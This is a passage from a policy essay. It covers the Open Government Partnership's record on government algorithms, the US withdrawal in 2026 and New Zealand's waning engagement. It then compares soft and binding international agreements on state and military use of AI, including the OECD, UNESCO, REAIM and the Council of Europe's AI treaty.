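The order of events suggests that the review helped. Britain also had more to lose than most members, because it wanted a leading role. By March 2026 it had agreed to co-chair the partnership, according to the UK Government's *Participation in the Seventh UK National Action Plan for Open Government* (2026). But the improvement was mostly in drafting. When the OGP lifted the review, the British forum had not met for a year, and it did not meet for another five months. A government comes off the list once it meets the requirements at the next stage that the IRM assesses, so a well-run drafting process can be enough. The better process produced no commitment on algorithms.

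Luxembourg received a letter in February 2022, went under review in September and withdrew in December. It may have left for reasons other than the review, but a penalty that only lowers a member's standing cannot constrain a government willing to leave.

### The United States leaves

The White House's *Fifth U.S. Open Government National Action Plan* (2022) contained 36 commitments on access to data and research, public participation, government services, corruption and criminal justice. None concerned the government's own use of AI. The plan mentions AI once, in a passage about an existing competition, run with Britain, to find privacy-protecting ways to train AI models.

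In its December 2025 report on the plan, the Open Government Partnership rated 31 of the 36 commitments as complete or substantially complete. It found moderate results for 22 and significant results for none. Completion was high partly because many commitments were already required by law or under way at agencies. Officials had finished one, a standard procedure for researchers seeking confidential statistics, before adopting the plan. Civil society groups said the White House had left out or diluted their proposals.

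The process improved halfway through. In September 2023 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, opened a secretariat with a budget of $1 million a year. The secretariat split the commitments into 70 pieces of work and found that few had a named official in charge, so it tried to identify who was responsible for the rest. It also created an advisory committee of 15 people, 11 of them from outside the federal government. The committee first met in October 2024, a month before the presidential election. The new administration disbanded it in February 2025.

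By then President Trump had also revoked several executive orders that the plan's commitments relied on. One had required agencies to write plans for serving disadvantaged communities. Another had created public scorecards on environmental justice, and their website later went offline. The IRM concluded that these reversals had "undermined or halted" the reforms, and that many of the gains had been vulnerable because they lacked strong legal safeguards.

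In March 2025, 11 American civil society groups asked the Open Government Partnership (OGP) to review the United States immediately. The steering committee declined, citing a lack of precedent, according to E Pluribus Unum's *Coalition asks Open Government Partnership to place the U.S. government under review*. In July the groups tried again through the Response Policy, a separate complaints procedure. OGP staff accepted the complaint on 13 August and published terms for a consultant on 3 November, according to the OGP's *Response Policy Case*. The United States withdrew from the OGP on 15 January 2026, with immediate effect. On 3 February, before the complaint had reached a finding, the OGP (2026) told the groups that it had closed the case because the policy applies only to participating countries.

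In its withdrawal letter, the General Services Administration (2026) argued that the OGP eroded American sovereignty, promoted divisive ideologies such as "feminism" and "climate alarmism", let governments "project the illusion of reform", and had taken more than $5.6 million from American taxpayers without significant benefit.

The Open Government Partnership (2026) replied that participation had always been optional and that the partnership did not control national policy or prescribe an ideology. It also cited independent assessments that found measurable improvements in many countries. Its public statement added that membership "does not create legal obligations", as it had always maintained. Nextgov's *US withdraws from the Open Government Partnership* (2026) reported the administration's reasons and the view of the partnership's advocates, who saw the exit as part of a wider retreat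 from transparency that included removing government data from public websites.

The OGP has the stronger argument on sovereignty, since it could not compel the United States to do anything. But the letter also objected to outsiders who "pass judgment" on an elected government, which the IRM does, and the IRM had published its critical report the month before. The letter cited no OGP decision as an example of the ideology it objected to, and the Biden White House itself chose the equity commitments in the American plan. The money at issue has come to about $400,000 a year since 2011.

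The charge of ineffectiveness is harder to dismiss. E Pluribus Unum's *Embracing illiberalism, Trump administration withdraws from global Open Government Partnership* condemns the withdrawal but agrees that the OGP had been ineffective in the United States. It blames three presidents, including Obama, whose original design left out Congress and the press. The Trump administration caused part of the poor record it complained about, by reversing results that the IRM had rated as moderate. Still, the criticism of the design seems right to me, because only the executive branch joined the partnership and it could end the whole process with a two-page letter.

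The US government's departure from the Open Government Partnership (OGP) changed little for AI. A statute still requires federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems. Austin's promise to assess the AI tools it buys can also continue, because the city belongs to the OGP in its own right and local members have their own rules.

### New Zealand stays, with less to do

New Zealand lost interest more gradually, as its completion rate fell from 100% to 75% and then to 38%. The change of government in November 2023 accounts for much of the last drop, because the new coalition had other priorities and cut spending. The Open Government Partnership's report on the fourth plan found that lack of money hindered six of the eight commitments, including the one on algorithms. No agency had received extra money for this work.

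But the decline began before the election. The Expert Advisory Panel, six people from civil society who advised officials on the plan, ended its term in June 2023, and the government did not renew or replace it. Consultants had already studied options for a permanent forum, but nothing came of their report, and the public did not see it until December 2024. Officials held two progress meetings with civil society in 2023 and none in 2024, when they invited questions by email instead.

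The Public Service Commission wrote a report on the country's future in the OGP by 20 December 2023, weeks after the coalition took office. Papers the Commission released a year later show that the government had considered withdrawing, though it ultimately stayed.

New Zealand had by then failed to meet two of the OGP's minimum requirements, to keep a forum and to present results at meetings. This had no effect on its status, because the OGP had given members a grace period to adapt to its new standards. The same grace period had protected the United States, whose drafting process also fell short. In 2025 the OGP also temporarily stopped enforcing some of the time limits for all members. A member losing interest in these years therefore faced little risk from the rules.

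Staying had some value because the IRM could still question officials about the Algorithm Charter, which survived the change of government as a voluntary text. In July 2026 the IRM was taking public comments on its review of the fifth plan. But the government kept its membership by promising less, with half as many commitments in the new plan as in the last.

### New rules and a pause in monitoring

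On 4 February 2026, less than three weeks after the American exit, the steering committee approved the new framework that lets governments submit commitments one at a time. It also replaces the old penalties. The Open Government Partnership now judges separately whether a member is active and whether it consults properly.

A national government that goes a year without a commitment under way receives a notice. After two years it goes on a public watch list and cannot hold a governance post unless it gives a timetable for starting again. After three years it becomes inactive and loses its vote and its eligibility for awards. After four years it loses its membership and has to reapply. It can stop the process before then by starting a single commitment.

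These steps are clearer than the old ones and follow automatically, so the steering committee no longer has to overcome its reluctance to act against a fellow member. They are also slow. The last American plan ended in December 2024. If the United States had stayed and done nothing, and the new timetable had run from that date, it would have joined the watch list in December 2026 and lost its membership in December 2028, a month before the next president takes office. A president could ignore the OGP for almost a whole term and lose only a vote and a few posts.

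The OGP has a separate process for faults in consultation, and it responds to technical ones, such as a missed notice, with advice and publicity. Fundamental faults lead to review, then probation, then withdrawal, and a government on probation loses its vote. This would be a stronger response to a case like New Zealand's, as long as the OGP did not waive the requirements again.

In *Letter from OGP CEO Aidan Eyakuze on the Updated Action Framework*, Eyakuze (2026) argues that the changes will help reformers seize political openings and keep up momentum through transitions. This argument has some merit, because a commitment can now last up to six years and so need not expire around an election. A new minister would also have to ask the forum before dropping a commitment, but in New Zealand there was no forum to ask.

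The monitoring body, the Independent Reporting Mechanism, has paused the briefs it wrote for governments before they drafted a plan and its reviews of new plans that arrived after 4 February, according to its report for the year to March 2026. The briefs and reviews together made up 21 of its 48 publications that year. It still reports on results when a plan ends, checks four-year plans at the midpoint, and gives advice on request.

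The pause in reviews removes the earliest check, which covers how governments word their promises. At that stage, the IRM could see that Britain had promised almost nothing on algorithms, two years before the final report confirmed it. Britain now plans to add commitments one by one. If it makes a new one on algorithms before the reviews resume, no official assessor will rate the wording while it can still be changed.

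In July 2026 the IRM was still consulting on its new method and expected to finish by the end of the year. The three outside experts who oversee its work leave on 31 December; the steering committee had extended their terms so that they could see the change through. New commitments have also slowed. Open Government Partnership's *Partnership in Motion* counts 15 national members that submitted commitments in 2025–2026. If 73 countries each wrote a plan every two years, there would be about 36. Some plans run for four years, and the suspended deadlines probably explain part of the gap.

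### Do binding rules last longer?

Governments can undo binding rules too. The table compares what happened to seven reforms when a new government took over. Five come from the American plan, and the IRM's account of them ends in late 2025.

| Reform | Basis | What the next government did |
|---|---|---|
| US database of police misconduct | Executive order | Revoked the order |
| US environmental justice scorecards | Executive order | Revoked the order |
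| US search tool for government records | Justice Department project | Kept and upgraded the tool |
| US rules on the independence of statistical agencies | Regulation that a statute requires | Had not reversed them by late 2025 |
| US register of company owners | Statute and regulation | Stopped enforcing parts of it |
| New Zealand register of company owners | Action-plan promise | Decided against a public register |
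| UK duty to publish algorithm records | Internal mandate | Kept the duty |

The American company ownership register is the most troubling case for those who hope voluntary commitments will become law. Several American action plans had called for legislation requiring companies to disclose their real owners. Congress passed it, the Treasury wrote the regulation, and companies began filing in January 2024. In March 2025, although Congress had not repealed the statute, the Treasury announced that it would stop enforcing some of the requirements. It later said it expected to delete the information on American companies. A later administration could resume enforcement without a new vote, which is an advantage over a lapsed promise, but it would have to collect the data again.

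The reforms that lasted differed from those that did not in their political ties as well as their legal form. The scorecards and the police database were closely tied to President Biden's agenda, so his successor had a political reason to end them. A better search tool attracts little political opposition, and this one outlived the change of government without a statute of its own. However, the new administration dismissed some of the staff who answer requests for records.

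Soft commitments can also last when successive governments want the same thing. American plans under Obama, Trump and Biden all included promises to open up federally funded research. By September 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, had begun to apply its updated policy. But at the time, the website that gathered the agencies' plans had disappeared and the administration was reviewing policies not yet in force.

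For rules on AI, an internal mandate has done better than any of these promises. Britain's duty to publish algorithm records survived the change of government in July 2024. The new government could have cancelled it without a vote, so it survived partly because both parties found it tolerable. A statute is harder to escape quietly. The European Union delayed its registration duty for high-risk AI, but it had to propose the change in public and get the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

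Treaties add one more protection, because leaving does not cancel what a state already owes. The European Convention on Human Rights, which claimants used to stop the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI, requires a state to give six months' notice before leaving and keeps it answerable for violations it committed before its departure. In the OGP, by contrast, the complaint against the United States ended because the country had left.

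## What follows for international agreements on how states use AI?

Like OGP commitments, most international agreements on how states use AI are voluntary, and governments can usually abandon them with few consequences. But some are much more precise than others, and a few include checks on what governments do. The OGP's record gives some idea of how much these differences matter.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

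The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal compare international agreements on three dimensions of legalisation. Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds the states that join it. Precision is how exactly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority states give to third parties, such as courts, to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. An agreement can be high on one dimension and low on another.

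Suppose several governments agree to deal with biased software in welfare offices. They could sign a treaty to "promote fairness", which would bind them to almost nothing. Or they could issue a joint press release in which each welfare ministry promises to test every fraud score before using it and to publish the error rates by 1 July. The press release would have no legal force, but anyone could see in July who had kept the promise. Delegation depends on who checks compliance, which could be the ministries themselves, a committee of the same governments, or an inspector whom no minister can dismiss.

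The OGP imposes little obligation. The precision of its commitments varies even within one plan. For example, Britain promised both to publish 95% of its larger tenders and to "gauge the feasibility" of a study on algorithms. The OGP delegates some authority, because the IRM rates commitments even when the government disagrees, but the IRM cannot order governments to act.

### The OECD and UNESCO recommendations

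The OECD's members adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2024. The Recommendation contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy, which cover research, the wider AI industry, regulation, skills and international cooperation. The principles apply to governments that use AI, but none of the five policy areas is specifically about governments' own AI systems.

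In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published an index that measures how far countries have implemented the Recommendation. The index covers the same five policy areas and combines existing indicators with new ones. It also measures national AI capabilities, so a country with strong universities and a large AI industry could score well even if its welfare ministry used a harmful fraud-scoring system. OECD staff, who work for the governments they assess, do the scoring.

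In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which specifically rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. UNESCO follows it up with readiness assessments, in which a government and UNESCO review the country's laws, institutions and skills. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a survey by the American policy group CAIDP, reports that many countries have carried out an assessment and treats this as a sign of progress. That progress is in preparation, since an assessment can find that a country has no law on police surveillance but isn't meant to find out which AI systems the police use.

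### Promises about military AI

Soft law also covers military AI. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that 47 states had endorsed it by that November. The declaration's ten measures include reviewing whether military AI complies with international law, training the people who use it, defining what each system is for, testing it throughout its life, and being able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

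These are sensible measures, but it would be hard to show that a state had broken one. Six of the ten depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", as in "appropriate safeguards". Endorsing states also promise to publish "appropriate information" about what they have done, and each state decides what counts as appropriate. The Declaration sets no deadlines, names no responsible agencies and has no outside assessor, though one measure calls for documentation that the state's own defence personnel can audit.

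The American draft of February 2023 also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version the 47 states endorsed does not mention nuclear weapons.

A second series of promises comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, compares the three so far:

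| Summit | States that endorsed the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 40, of 85 that attended | No | No |

An expert commission had recommended that the 2026 summit back a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a shared network of experts, but the final document included none of the three. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that some delegates also blamed the low number of signatures on tension between the United States and its European allies, which made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly.

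### The Council of Europe's treaty

Unlike voluntary open-government commitments, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024, is binding on its parties. It focuses on state use, and each party must apply it to AI that public authorities use or that companies use on their behalf. For other private companies, each party can either apply the treaty's rules or take other measures. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this scope partly to the treaty's origin in a human rights organisation.

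Unlike the recent AI commitments in action plans, the treaty requires parties to give people enough information to contest a decision that AI made or substantially informed, and a way to complain to the authorities. Each party must also set up an independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance at home, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining.

The duties leave governments some discretion, because parties "adopt or maintain" measures in a way that suits their own legal systems, and a government may decide that its existing laws are enough. Parties report to the Conference of the Parties, which is made up of representatives of the same governments. It can make recommendations, but it can't rule that a party has broken the treaty, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. At the international level, this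 binding treaty delegates less than the OGP does, because no outside researcher grades what each government has done.

A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence. A government could therefore exempt a system for screening travellers by classifying it as national security.

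While states were still drafting the AI treaty, CINGO, the body that represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, published *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023). The paper started from the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member state must ratify and which has no general exemption for security. Under that convention, a state may limit privacy to protect national security, but only under a law and only as far as necessary in a democratic society, and the European Court of Human Rights decides whether it has met that test. European states remain under the court's jurisdiction whatever the AI treaty leaves out. The AI treaty's security exemption matters more for signatories outside Europe, such as the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, which are outside its jurisdiction.

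The treaty also lacks the five ratifications it needs to take effect, at least three of which must come from member states of the Council of Europe. By the Council's count, Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026. But *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the record in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026, and no date for entry into force. The Union is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Even if the other four ratifications came in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

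### Autonomous weapons: a deadline without a legal form

States may soon write another binding agreement, on weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human oversight. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, agreed in Geneva to develop rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Because all 128 parties have to agree, a few objections were enough to block a commitment to binding rules.

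The Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Campaigners responded that the technology could now outpace the diplomacy. Both descriptions fit, because the parties set a date for the text but postponed the question that had divided them most.

The argument was mostly about obligation, but the drafters also have to settle the other two dimensions. A binding rule would add little to the Political Declaration if it required "appropriate" human judgement and let each army decide what is appropriate. If a rule limited how long a weapon may search for targets without an operator's approval, outsiders would at least know what to look for, even if the rule were not binding.

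### The instruments side by side

The Geneva rules do not exist yet, so the table leaves them out.

| | OGP action plans | OECD Recommendation | UNESCO Recommendation | Political Declaration | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | No | No | No | No | Yes, for parties once in force |
| Precision | From numerical targets to studies of feasibility | General principles | General, but rules out social scoring and mass surveillance | Ten general measures | General duties; each party picks the means |
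| Named agency and deadline | Both, for each commitment | Neither | Neither | Neither | A domestic overseer; first report within two years |
| Independent scoring | Yes, by the IRM | Index by the OECD's own staff | Assessment by the government with UNESCO | None | No international scorer; independent overseer at home |
| Seat for civil society | Half the steering committee, plus national forums | Advisory | Advisory | None | Public hearings possible, no vote |
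| Cost of leaving | A letter and some bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | About three months' notice, then the same |
| Security exemptions | None in the rules, but plans rarely cover security agencies | None stated | None stated | Covers armed forces; each state judges itself | National security optional, defence excluded |

Of the five, the OGP has the most specific promises and the most independent scoring, and it is the only one in which civil society shares control. If soft law of this kind works, it should work best there. But the earlier evidence on algorithms shows that the OGP has achieved little, so there is reason to expect even less from agreements that name no responsible agencies, set no deadlines and have no assessors.

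The comparison is a little unfair to the OECD and UNESCO texts, which were meant to set common principles and leave governments to write the details at home. It therefore makes sense to look at those details.

### What governments have done since

No published evaluation traces a change in a particular government system to any of these agreements. The broader surveys measure whether governments act on the AI policies they have adopted, which is less direct evidence of the agreements' effects.

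Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation for 55% of the policies they examined for their index, and for 45% of those in the Global South. They also found credible evidence that 35 of the 135 governments used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk, a category that includes mass surveillance and social scoring. Nearly all of the world's governments belonged to UNESCO when its Recommendation ruled out both practices. The Recommendation may still have had some effect, since the number might have been higher without it, but these governments have clearly not felt obliged to stop.

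The OECD's 2026 survey of digital government found something similar in richer countries. The average score rose from 0.61 in 2023 to 0.70 in 2025, but Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* reports that countries were better at writing strategies than at carrying them out and monitoring the results. Only 28% of the countries systematically evaluate the results of their use of AI in government, according to a summary of the survey by the newsletter isoclivecivic. Slightly more than half have guidance on buying AI. A government that never evaluates its AI systems is unlikely to notice when one breaks a principle it has endorsed.

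Soft law has most clearly influenced the wording of later laws. In November 2023, the OECD's members agreed to redefine an AI system as, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Council of Europe's treaty copies this definition almost word for word, and the EU's AI Act uses a close variant. The OECD's non-binding definition therefore helped decide which government software the treaty and the Act cover.

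That influence can also leave harmful systems uncovered. Australia's Robodebt scheme needed only simple arithmetic, so it would probably not count as AI under a definition based on inference. Neither text would then have applied to one of the most harmful automated schemes on record. Canada's directive covers such software because its scope depends on what a system does to people. Drafters who want to limit how states treat their citizens would do better to copy Canada's approach.

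### Lessons the OGP record supports

The best-supported lesson is to set exact milestones, because early OGP commitments that had them tended to do better than the rest. Britain's commitment on algorithms lacked them, and officials were able to complete it by discussing a study.

The Political Declaration could adopt this approach without becoming a treaty. One of its measures calls on senior officials to oversee high-consequence military AI "effectively and appropriately". A version written like a good action plan might name the deputy defence minister, require her approval before the ministry signs a contract for any such system, and commit the ministry to publish each March how many systems she had approved, sent back and refused. These numbers would not describe any weapon, and they would include systems the state decided against, which almost no existing scheme records.

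Promises also do better when they come with money, which most of New Zealand's fourth plan lacked, and when a law is already on its way, as it was for Britain's procurement commitment. The procurement bill would probably have passed without the commitment, so the British case shows that a promise can influence what a law contains, but not that it can produce a law.

Governments could use voluntary open-government commitments to promise to ratify treaties on AI. Britain signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it. It could use the action plan it is now writing to promise to put the treaty before Parliament by a fixed date, together with a way for people to contest automated decisions. Campaigners would then have a date and a text to press for. There is little sign of this so far. Britain became the OGP's lead government co-chair in October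 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Open Government that Delivers* (2026) lists five priorities for the year: civil society, public participation, reliable information, corruption, and renewing the partnership. None of these is the state's use of AI.

The complaint against the United States lapsed when it left the OGP. Although this is thin evidence for changing how agreements are designed, an agreement could require that any open inquiry continue, and its findings be published, after a state leaves. This would place no extra burden on a government that intends to stay.

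### Lessons it cannot support

OGP members chose to join and had to meet minimum standards of openness first. China and Russia are not members. A mechanism that nudges governments that already want a reputation for openness may have no effect on those that don't, and the OGP's data can't show how those governments would respond.

The Open Government Partnership's action plans also rarely cover security agencies. Its record doesn't show that soft law fails to restrain armies, because hardly anyone has tried to restrain them through the partnership.

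Rivalry also makes promises about military AI harder to keep. A state that gives up a useful weapon may lose a war to a rival that keeps it, whereas Britain loses nothing to France if it publishes its welfare algorithms and France does not. Dawn describes governments at the 2026 summit as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by breaking a deal whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept it. The argument that weak enforcement produces shallow promises is stronger here because states gain more by cheating.

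The IRM's method would also be hard to apply to a targeting system, because it relies on public documents and on what civil society groups have seen. The documents on such a system are secret, and the groups have seen nothing of it. Arms control has usually relied on inspectors, satellites and counts of physical objects, and there is much less to count with software.

States may nonetheless follow some of the Political Declaration's measures more consistently than a comparison with the OGP suggests. An army wants its weapons to hit their targets, so it has its own reasons to test them and train the people who use them. Because it would do this without any agreement, its testing and training are not evidence that the agreement constrains it.

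### The case for soft law

Supporters of soft law argue that it is faster than binding law, easier to adapt, and often the only kind that rivals will accept. The dates support the claim about speed. The Political Declaration gained 47 endorsements in nine months. The Council of Europe's treaty had one ratification in its first 21 months, and states discussing autonomous weapons took more than ten years to agree to write rules. Abbott and Snidal give reasons to expect this, arguing that soft agreements are easier to reach, infringe less on sovereignty, let states learn while the facts are uncertain, and help states with different aims compromise.

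In September 2026 an OECD working group of government officials began studying agentic AI, systems that pursue goals over long periods with little supervision. The group's first article, *Governing with agentic AI*, warns that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements to govern them. The OECD's members can amend their Recommendation when they agree on a new text, whereas an amendment to the Council of Europe's treaty takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

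The best evidence on rivals comes from the United States and China. Both endorsed the first REAIM document in 2023. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries seem very unlikely to have signed a treaty on the subject that year.

Opponents can reply that signing quickly does not guarantee quick effects, and that the support did not last, since neither country endorsed the 2026 document. Rivals also avoid soft law once the promise becomes both specific and general. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a non-binding 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. The obstacle was the resolution's content, and making it non-binding did not win their support.

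The statement by Biden and Xi may be a shallow promise, if neither leader had any plan to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It could still build confidence between the two states, because each learned that the other was willing to affirm human control publicly, and officials who later proposed giving the decision to a machine would have to explain the change. But it doesn't show that either state gave anything up.

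The same flexibility that lets governments update soft law easily also lets them weaken it, as the missing nuclear clause in the Political Declaration suggests. Treaties can be adaptable too. Parties can supplement the Council of Europe's framework treaty with further instruments, and its general duties would cover an AI agent in a benefits office without any amendment.

### The case that it displaces binding rules

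In *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) distinguish cases in which hard and soft law are alternatives, complements or antagonists. Those who fear that voluntary promises on state AI will displace binding rules see the two as antagonists. A government that dislikes a proposed law can point to a declaration it has already signed and claim that the problem is being dealt with. Each summit document also takes up some of diplomats' and campaigners' limited time.

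The evidence fits this worry. Adams and colleagues found that 164 of 215 recent AI frameworks, about three-quarters, were non-binding, and that only 28 of the 135 countries had independent oversight bodies for AI. The clearest example is Geneva, where about 100 countries asked for binding rules but got a process that may produce a non-binding text.

This argument has the same weakness as the argument for the OGP's influence, which is that it needs a counterfactual. If no government was about to pass a binding rule, a voluntary one displaced nothing. In Geneva, the requirement for consensus blocked the majority, and it would have done so even if nobody had written a declaration on military AI. The Political Declaration's drafters also anticipated the objection, since the text says that endorsing states will promote it "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" elsewhere. A diplomat can still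 cite the Declaration as a reason to go no further, but the text does not support that use.

There is also direct evidence of soft law and binding law working together. The Council of Europe's treaty uses the OECD's definition, and the United States launched the Political Declaration and signed the treaty the following year. But signing required little of it, and it has not ratified. These cases show that soft law can supply wording for a binding text, but not that it brings one about. The same governments that borrow the wording still exempt security from the rules.

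States that want binding rules could adopt them without waiting for their rivals. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters, in a report carried by The News International, that states should consider negotiating on autonomous weapons outside the UN framework. Most of the world's countries took a similar approach in 1997, when they agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in a treaty that the United States, Russia and China never joined. The ban changed what many armies stockpiled and used. The treaty has lasted far longer than most summit declarations, but rivalry weakened it too. In 2025, five European states that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving because they feared an attack.

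The Geneva talks could provide a better test than anything so far of whether soft law displaces binding law. Delegates who oppose a binding text have two years to explain why in public. If states that endorsed the Political Declaration repeatedly cite it as their reason, that would be direct evidence that soft law is hindering a binding agreement. If they object to the limits themselves, they would have voted the same way without the declaration.
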